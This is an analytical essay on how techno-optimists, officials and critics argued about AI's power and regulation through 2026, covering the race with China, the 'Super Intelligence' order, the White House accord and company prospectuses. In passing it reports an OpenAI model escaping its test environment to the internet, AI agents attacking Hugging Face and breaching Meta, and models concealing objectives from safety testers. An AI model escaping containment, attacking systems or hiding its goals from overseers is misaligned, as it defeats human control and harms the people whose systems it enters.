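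Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic" and that there was no guarantee the competition would last. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, was more definite, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, replied that this depended on what Krishnan meant by "imminent". If Krishnan meant within six months or perhaps a year, he had a reasonable case based on GPT-5. If he meant within years rather than decades, which is what matters for policy, one model could not disprove the claim that AGI is imminent. Mowshowitz compared the mistake to dismissing a 1906 warning of a great-power war because none had come by 1911.

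He also thought people had misjudged GPT-5. It was a small improvement on o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, but a very large one on the original GPT-4. Users had already got used to much of that progress through the models OpenAI released in between. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 for efficiency rather than maximum size, so it was a poor test of what greater scale could achieve. Even Gary Marcus, who wrote in The New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking, expected AGI in about eight to fifteen years. Mowshowitz thought that was soon enough to justify expensive preparations.

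Mowshowitz also criticized the other side's predictions. In March 2025 Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and Mowshowitz counted this as plainly false. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still expected companies to be able to build the "powerful AI" of Amodei's essay by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if they could. He therefore argued in his reply to Krishnan only that GPT-5 had not settled the question, which is much easier to defend than a forecast with a specific date.

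Later progress supports him. On an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, a rise of 24 points in 29 months. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, a rise of 17 points in thirteen months, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The index can't show how many points AGI would need, and Epoch dates the faster pace to 2024, before GPT-5 was released. But the most common reading of GPT-5, that progress had stalled, was wrong.

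Sacks's evidence did support part of his argument, but that part also became weaker, because he had once seen vigorous competition and by September 2026 he saw a duopoly.

### August and September 2026: too powerful to slow down

A year after his post about the doomers, Sacks was describing AI as too powerful to centralise, and Zuckerberg was promising everyone superintelligence within a few years. "Tool" now usually meant something its user controls, however capable it is. Techno-optimists had gone from promising cheap services and faster growth to promising superintelligence.

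The race with China became an argument against any delay. In August Sacks attacked a proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. He attributed the proposal to Amodei and to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and compared the body to the federal agencies that approve drugs and aircraft, which take years. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying, "China's gonna win if we do this." If a few months' delay could decide the future of the world, AI is a very unusual technology. Sacks can believe that and still oppose the proposal, but he can't also reassure people by comparing AI to the steam engine.

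On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

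These endorsements suggest that optimists had not settled on winning the race. Musk and Altman both promise extraordinary abundance, and both run companies that compete to build the most capable models. But agreeing in public is easy. Altman's pledge covered the evaluators, and neither man promised to slow down by any particular amount.

Sacks told CBS News in an interview published on 14 September, "I think this is becoming a panic," and he left it to developers to make sure their technology is safe. That argument is one of the oldest in the dispute. Andreessen had also called the fear of AI a panic in 2023, although that was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

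### A new name and an accord

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence".

Trump's reason was that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He had asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 respondents preferred "super", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor, objected that "super intelligence" already means an intellect that greatly exceeds that of people in virtually all domains, and that using the term now seemed premature.

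The order's legal definition of "Super Intelligence" does not support a claim that AGI is imminent, although the order looks like an official statement of one. The full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* defines the term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. An ordinary spam filter would therefore count as "Super Intelligence" under the order.

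The order therefore uses a name that suggests a machine that exceeds people, but its definition describes a tool that works towards goals its users have chosen. Trump also says in the order that AI systems "amplify human ingenuity", which is Andreessen's argument that AI augments people. He gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the systems' greater abilities. Such a definition could turn the name into a real claim about what AI can do.

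The comparison with earlier technologies had also changed. In February 2025, Vance had ranked AI with the steam engine. Trump now told reporters that SI was "bigger than the industrial revolution, far bigger than the internet".

Hindustan Times reported that Trump wanted the name to improve the public's view of AI, and cited a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. A name that makes AI sound more powerful seems unlikely to reassure people who fear that it is already too powerful.

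The same day, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the executives as Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that the controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. The text leaves open whether its steps will later become law.

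In Paris, Vance had declined to talk about safety. Nineteen months later, the President signed an accord that was almost entirely about it, and Huang and Zuckerberg signed too. The accord asks for a board committee on chemical weapons, which nobody asks of a company that makes ordinary office software, so the signatories accepted, at least on paper, that AI poses special dangers. The next month, Huang told Fortune that AI is completely in our control. He could mean that controls like these will keep it so, but in that case AI's safety depends on the controls.

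Trump drew a different lesson from such incidents, which strengthened his view that the industry can oversee itself, according to Israel National News's *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. Trump said he believed the models were "going to be used for the good". That addresses misuse by people, but nobody had directed the OpenAI model to escape. He also ruled out slowing down, because "whoever wins SI is going to win".

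### October to December 2026

The US government kept pursuing leadership and safety together. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on keeping America ahead. The Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?", iDNES.cz, 2026) adds that Trump does not share experts' fears of losing control and thinks nobody can hold AI back. But in September the United States and China had agreed to start a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two countries would have less use for such a channel if they expected nothing worse than ordinary industrial accidents.

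IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a November summary of a report by India Narrative, identified the weak point in this approach. The government wants to manage the risks without slowing development, but it depends on the companies to tell it what the risks are. A company could exploit that dependence or honestly miss a risk.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. By the end of 2026, each was to form its internal team and hire an auditor. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for its controls and aim to have its board committee meet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the controls should "monitor the alignment of models" and make sure models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". The White House had spent 2025 talking about opportunity, but it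 was now using the language of people who worry about misalignment and asking companies to check whether their models did what people intended.

Outsiders can check whether a company meets the dates, but the dates are still promises. A company could meet all of them by hiring an auditor who sees very little.

### Did one argument replace another?

All three arguments were in use both before 2025 and after GPT-6 Astra. This contradicts the three-step story, in which each argument should have faded as the next one spread.

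| Argument | An early example | A late example |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only a machine | Andreessen, June 2023: AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will | Huang, May 2026: AI is "not alive" and consists of "computers and software" |
| AGI is not close | LeCun, late 2024: systems trained mainly on text are less intelligent than a house cat | Steven Pinker, 2026: intelligence has built-in limits |
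| AI is powerful, so win the race or spread it | Andreessen, June 2023: the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI | Zuckerberg, August 2026: superintelligence for everyone |

Pinker, a psychologist known for his books on human progress, still makes the argument about capability. He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He complained that Pinker had been doubting further progress since GPT-2 in 2019.

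Alexander is right that the same doubt has proved wrong several times, but his argument needs one more premise, because a series can rise forever without passing a particular level. Pinker's point about experiments is a good reason to expect some kinds of progress to be slow, as with drug trials. But a system could have the limits Pinker describes and still be better than any person at most intellectual work.

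The balance-of-power argument has spread to people who expect a takeoff. In November 2026, Liron Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist with nearly 60,000 followers on X, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Prakash expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human, but he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

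Prakash's reason is that AI is a "multiplayer game". Somebody has to pay for every data centre, and he thinks this will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He also doubts that self-improvement is as powerful as doomers believe. These are reasons to think the danger is smaller, but they don't rule it out. He gives a 5 percent chance that every human will have exchanged their body for silicon by 2050, so he thinks the world might change beyond recognition. A market in which many companies pay for data centres could also produce an outcome that none of them wanted.

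Sacks follows the three-step story most closely, since he called AGI overhyped in August 2025 and AI too powerful to centralise a year later. But in both years he wanted many competing companies and little regulation, and thought the most likely disaster was concentrated power. He changed his mind about how powerful the technology was. That was reasonable after a year of rapid progress, but it was also a good time to ask whether the policy should change.

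Meta's leaders don't fit this pattern. In July, Zuckerberg treated superintelligence as inevitable. In November, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink that assumption. As Common Dreams reported, Wang also wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". Wang thinks very powerful AI is close, but his conclusion is almost the opposite of his employer's.

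Sacks himself has described a danger that should be impossible if AI is "only a machine". In a clip that circulated on 1 December 2026, quoted by Freedom Bunker, he said his biggest worry was that a company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, "free to reject the instructions of humans". He called this a recipe for Frankenstein, and he had Anthropic in mind. If training can produce a machine that refuses to obey, being a machine does not guarantee obedience. The companies that trained the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face and in Meta's own breach had not set out to create a new species, and their models still did things that nobody wanted. This weakens a reply Sacks could make, that the danger comes from one company's unwise choice.

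## Why would someone say both, and do their opponents do the same?

Techno-optimists might call AI just a tool and also say that AGI is imminent for at least five reasons. A speaker may have changed their mind, as Sacks did. They may also stress different things to different audiences, switch between two meanings of a word when challenged, or honestly answer two different questions. Finally, the two claims may come from different people, because techno-optimists disagree with one another.

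None of these explanations requires anyone to lie, and several can be true at once. But they predict different patterns in what people say and when.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Evidence that would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Different audiences | In the same month, customers hear that AI will transform everything and regulators hear that it is ordinary | The speaker answers the same question differently in front of another audience |
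| Shift of meaning under challenge | A bold claim, then a modest one when somebody objects, then the bold one again | The bold claim returns although the speaker never answered the objection |
| Different questions | Each answer stays the same, whoever asks | When someone asks both questions together, the speaker gives both answers and explains how they fit |
| Change of mind | One claim before a certain date and the other after it | The old claim stops, and any advice that depended on it changes |
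| Disagreement within the camp | Each person is consistent, but the camp as a whole is not | The conflict disappears once a reader sorts the statements by speaker |

Huang's statements give some support to the idea that people make each claim to a different audience. He told customers at a sales event that AI is not a tool, and he told a magazine that it is completely in our control. But he also warned customers that agents need strict limits. Different audiences can't explain Andreessen's 2023 essay, which both compares AI to a toaster and promises an infinitely knowledgeable tutor.

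### The motte and the bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel gave the shift of meaning its usual name, the "motte and bailey". In a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, he explains that the bailey of a medieval castle was pleasant land behind a ditch, and the motte was a dark stone tower. The owners lived in the bailey, retreated to the motte when attacked, and came out again when the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is a claim that people want to make but can't easily defend, and the motte is a duller claim that they can defend.

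Shackel points out that a motte and bailey is a set of claims, and that the fallacy lies in offering an argument for the modest claim as if it supported the bold one. He also describes a "Troll's Truism", an ambiguous statement that is trivially true in one sense and exciting but false in another. "AI is a tool" can work this way. It is trivially true in the sense that people make and use AI, but many people dispute that AI therefore poses no special danger. If an interviewer objects that AI might act on its own, a speaker can reply that people built it and carry on as if that had answered the objection.

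Huang may have done something like this in 2026. When pressed in May about the risk of extinction, he said only that many smart people were working to prevent it. In July he called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense". He seems to have retreated to a more cautious claim and then returned to a bolder one, but two interviews with different questioners are weak evidence of this, and he may have believed all along that the work would succeed.

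A better test is to grant the modest claim and see whether the speaker accepts its implications. If AI is safe because engineers work hard on safety, the speaker should welcome someone checking the engineers' work. Huang partly passes, since he signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors.

Some people object that the charge is unfair when one person makes the bold claim and another makes the modest one. Shackel agrees that statements by different people don't add up to a fallacy, but he thinks people who profess the same doctrine are open to criticism if some advance the bold version while others defend the modest one. The forum post *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* gives a more innocent explanation, that the shift can happen without anyone planning it when many people argue for the same side.

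Shackel's criticism only works if the people concerned share a doctrine. Andrew Ng, who thinks AGI is far off, isn't responsible for Huang's announcement that it has arrived. The criticism would be fair if someone repeated Huang's announcement to sell chips and then quoted Ng to calm a regulator.

### Honest answers and changed minds

The most charitable explanation is that Huang was answering two separate questions, whether AI has reached human level and whether people will lose control of it. A person can honestly answer yes to the first and no to the second. The public record doesn't settle whether Huang was doing this, because interviewers have seldom asked him both questions together. An interviewer could ask him what about GPT-6 Astra makes him sure that people control it, even though it can match them at most intellectual work. A good answer would reconcile his two claims.

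A change of mind explains Sacks's statements better than anyone else's, although his policy advice stayed the same. He may always have opposed regulation for other reasons, such as his fear of concentrated power. If so, his advice never depended on the claim that AGI was overhyped.

### What companies tell investors

Company filings are a useful check on the idea of different audiences, because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their risks as well as their prospects. Before its stock market listing in 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, said in prospectus text reproduced by ChainCatcher that it expected its work on space and AI to bring "unprecedented global economic expansion, ushering in an era of abundance". In an earlier filing, it warned that AI data centres in orbit rely on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. Reuters'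 *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) called this far more cautious than the vision Musk had recently presented in public. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details* (Swift, 2026) also found blunt disclosures about the legal risks of Grok, the company's chatbot.

Here, investors received the warnings as well as the grand promises. The warnings don't show that Musk privately doubts his public vision, because a speech describes what he hopes to build, while a list of risk factors covers what might go wrong.

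Anthropic published its own prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share this concern. The company also said its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. It warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

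Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But length is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum's section ran to 50,400 words and its quantum computers are not generally seen as a threat to human survival.

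Anthropic's promises in the same document included cures for diseases and higher productivity in every part of the economy. The company also expected economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", according to a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic made this comparison with earlier technologies to describe how bad the disruption might be, whereas Andreessen used it to reassure people.

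### Inevitable but fragile?

The industry has made another pair of claims to politicians, that nobody can stop AI and that strict rules would ruin it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) looked for such ideas in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified over about 15 hours, on subjects from general principles of regulation to journalism and election deepfakes.

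Leach recorded each witness's employer and the interest they represented. She then marked passages of testimony, one to six lines long, that contained recurring ideas, and wrote memos about the understandings of AI that the speakers shared. She found three that the industry often put forward and senators often adopted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is unavoidable, and that American companies that build it are advancing American values.

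Her examples show how a claim can lose its qualifications. Altman told the senators that AI tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". A politician can therefore come to believe a stronger claim than the executive made, even if the executive was careful.

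William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, presented AI as inevitable when he testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses, so that Congress would not hinder innovation. Leach concludes that the industry called AI both inevitable and "fragile enough to require highly limited and permissive governance".

This conclusion is interesting but not well established. It appears in a single sentence at the end of the paper and is not one of the three ideas she coded. She doesn't count how often witnesses made either claim, and she reports no second coder. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names, eight of them labelled only as tech industry. Dally and Montgomery are different people who testified at different hearings, so disagreement within the camp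 could explain much of the conflict. The industry wasn't united behind permissive rules either, since Altman asked for a licensing agency when he testified.

Dally made both kinds of claim, since he also asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". The two claims are compatible, because AI may advance regardless of what Congress does, and America could still fall behind.

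That defence limits what else a witness can argue. If American law can make the country lose its lead, it can also affect how carefully the leading companies build AI. A witness who says the genie is out of the bottle can argue that Congress cannot prevent AI from existing, but not that it has no influence over the AI that American companies make.

### The race argument

One of the main arguments against regulation is now that it could make the US lose the race with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any danger oversight could remove. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He also quotes Vice President J.D. Vance's 2025 speech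 in Paris, where Vance said that too much regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services.

Someone who makes this argument treats AI as decisive but asks for no special rules for it. The United States raced to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and nobody concluded that plutonium needed no special controls. So a country can have good reasons both to hurry and to regulate. An advocate who uses the race to justify deregulation needs further premises, and Abiri identifies three.

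One assumption behind the race argument is that a lead will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up safety for an advantage that soon disappears. His figures come from a 2025 index and are now old. They could also support racing, because a country with a narrow lead could lose it through a short delay. But if rivals catch up within months regardless, being ahead is worth less than the race argument assumes.

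Another premise is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, which overstates the standards' role because both companies also needed better batteries and willing investors. Still, a good rule can direct innovation without stopping it.

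How much a law shrinks a lead in AI depends heavily on the kind of delay it causes. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a new law requires a one-month review of each finished model. If the companies keep training the next model during the review, every release comes out a month late, so the lead falls to five months and stays there. If the law instead adds a month to the development of each new generation of models, the lead disappears after six generations. Someone who opposes a rule because of China should say which kind of delay they expect.

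The last premise is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe. He expects deregulation to help hostile states spread disinformation in the near term, to put biological weapons within reach of more people later, and eventually to make companies deploy AGI they can't control. Each country then has a reason to drop its safeguards because the other might, and both end up less safe.

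Abiri makes his task easier by attacking the view that speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. Few politicians would say that if asked directly, and the White House has asked companies for safety controls. A more moderate defender could say that particular rules cause more delay than they are worth. That may be true, but the defender would have to show it for each rule, and a general appeal to China doesn't do that.

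### The case against rules that don't help

A better argument against regulating AI is that a law can slow down a vital technology without making it any safer. This argument doesn't depend on AI being ordinary or on there being a race, so even a person who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could accept it.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) combine this argument with the one about the race. "Little Tech" means start-ups rather than established giants. They say their firm will support politicians who favour start-ups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party. They argue that American technology, wealth and military power reinforce one another, and that start-ups lead American technology. In their account, large companies intervene in politics until a "wall of laws and regulations" keeps out competitors who can't afford to comply. They complain that regulators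 were being allowed to "hobble" AI as they had hobbled blockchain, and they want a government-wide programme to help American technology companies succeed against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU".

The point about the cost of compliance is sound. If a law requires two full-time employees to fill in reports, a start-up with 20 people must assign a tenth of its staff to the work, while a company with 20,000 assigns a hundredth of one percent. Exempting small companies helps, but a start-up might then stay small to keep its exemption, as Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, agreed in a conversation published by Lawfare.

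*The Little Tech Agenda* neither predicts AGI nor claims that AI is just a tool, so it isn't an example of combining the two claims. It also doesn't discuss what AI might do wrong. Andreessen and Horowitz want new companies to build defence systems "on the leading edge of autonomy and AI", and a reader might reasonably ask who will check that autonomous weapons work as intended.

They also note that American productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s, despite computers and the internet. They see this as stagnation and link it to regulatory capture. If they are right, removing bad rules would help AI bring abundance. But the slowdown may equally mean that even computers did little for growth.

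Four months later, Andreessen and Horowitz joined the leaders of Microsoft, one of the tech giants, in calling AI the most consequential innovation in a generation. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the printing press, electricity and the internet. Andreessen had used the same kind of comparison in 2023 to calm people's fears, so it can either magnify AI or play it down.

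The firm's staff have since developed a position far more specific than the toaster comparison. a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* argues that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, also from a16z, calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one and asks Congress to protect people from AI-related harms. Regulating use makes sense for fraud, where a person does something illegal with a working product. It doesn't cover harm that a model does before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

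The argument against useless rules therefore has to be made about particular rules. It works against a reporting requirement that nobody acts on, but not against a test that finds a dangerous fault before release, unless the delay would do more harm than the fault.

### Do the critics say both?

Critics of the industry have also called AI a tool, in almost the same words as Andreessen. Leach quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the term "AI" makes machines sound like autonomous thinkers instead of "tools that are created and used by people and companies". Agreeing on this description doesn't settle whether AI needs regulating. Andreessen uses it to resist new rules, while Bender thinks the people and companies that create and use the tools should obey such rules and be accountable for the results.

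The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI serves that power. It says the constant promise that AGI is near keeps investors paying for data centres and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. It adds that people who warn about extinction also help the industry, because they portray AI as immensely powerful. The institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

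That survey is some evidence against the imminence claim, although the systems have improved a lot since researchers answered it. The rest of the argument is about who gains from the claim, which can explain why companies repeat it but has no bearing on whether it is true.

The institute describes today's AI models as shallow and also says that current AI has "profound effects" on people. These claims are compatible. If a welfare office uses a crude program to decide who receives benefits, the program can ruin lives because it is crude. Eryk Salvaggio (2025) reasons the same way in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, where he calls AI systems extremely brittle and says that trusting them too much is among the biggest dangers.

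Sceptics who call AI useless and also a threat to jobs also have to explain how both can be true. Employers might replace a translator with a worse machine because it costs almost nothing, and customers might put up with the result. A sceptic who believes this should expect quality to fall, and perhaps some employers to rehire the people they dismissed. But a sceptic who predicts unemployment because the machine translates as well as a person can't also dismiss AGI on the grounds that AI is useless.

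Safety advocates who call present systems limited and future ones dangerous are consistent, as long as they say when they expect the change. Salvaggio describes a conference speaker who said that AI was disrupting markets less than expected, then answered the audience's questions as if it were causing immense economic upheaval. If the speaker meant this year in the talk and 2035 in the answers, the two claims didn't contradict each other, but the audience couldn't tell.

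Dates also let people find out who was wrong. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News. By the end of September 2027, it should be clearer whether he was right, although a warning about what AI could do is harder to check than a prediction of what it will do. James O’Sullivan complains in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century. That record is a good reason to distrust such forecasts, but the latest one could still be correct.

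### Laboratories that warn and build

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, directs much of his criticism at companies that warn about superintelligence while racing to build it. He thinks the warnings make executives look like humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, he says, politicians neglect people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by a computer.

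A company can believe, without contradiction, that AI might be catastrophic and that the world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders. Anthropic's prospectus still shows why the criticism is tempting. David Hsu, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic told the same investors both things, so the different-audiences explanation doesn't apply.

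But that reasoning is much like the race argument, with careless competitors in place of China. It works only if the lead lasts long enough to be useful, and it needs evidence that the company uses the time to make AI safer. Anyone making the argument also has to consider that Anthropic's own progress may speed up everyone else. Critics who demand such evidence from Vance should also demand it from Amodei.

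Boston 25 News observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. But the company has also lost business over its principles. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This suggests that its caution is more than marketing. But the refusal concerned what customers may do with AI, so it is little evidence about whether Anthropic would stop building a model it thought too dangerous.

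O'Sullivan's proposals don't depend on his account of the companies' motives. He would let workers help decide how software manages them, require developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and consider international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear superintelligence also want the last two. He presents superintelligence as a distraction from real problems, but some of his proposals would be useful if it arrived.

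### Why interest and hypocrisy settle so little

O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is not whether AGI is coming but who benefits from making people believe it. Knowing who benefits is useful when a listener has only the speaker's word, but a speaker's bias is not evidence that the claim is false. If an umbrella seller predicts rain every morning, whatever the sky looks like, his forecast is worthless. Someone who thought the chance of rain was 30 percent should keep that estimate, rather than lower it to 10 percent because the seller wants to sell umbrellas.

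Self-interest also can't show which claims in this dispute are false, because almost everyone has some and it can lead to opposite claims. Huang and Amodei both make money from AI, but Huang dismisses the fear of extinction and Amodei encourages it. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that effective consumer protection could be very costly for Andreessen and Horowitz's investments. That is a good reason to check what they say about regulation, but a rule that burdens start-ups for no benefit is a bad rule even if the person pointing it out owns start-ups.

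Salvaggio thinks the evidence for AGI is flimsy, but writes that the people who worry about it are not "cynics and frauds". An earlier essay, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, traces many fears about AI to a small online community that had long been preoccupied with the subject. It recommends scepticism but concedes that the origin of these beliefs "does not make them wrong".

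Hypocrisy also does little to settle whether AI is dangerous. Even if Anthropic were completely insincere about the danger, its models might still conceal their objectives from the people who test them, and Andreessen's argument that a machine can't have goals because it isn't alive would be no stronger. Similarly, catching Huang in a contradiction tells us something about his reliability, but evidence that AI is dangerous has to come from the behaviour of the systems.
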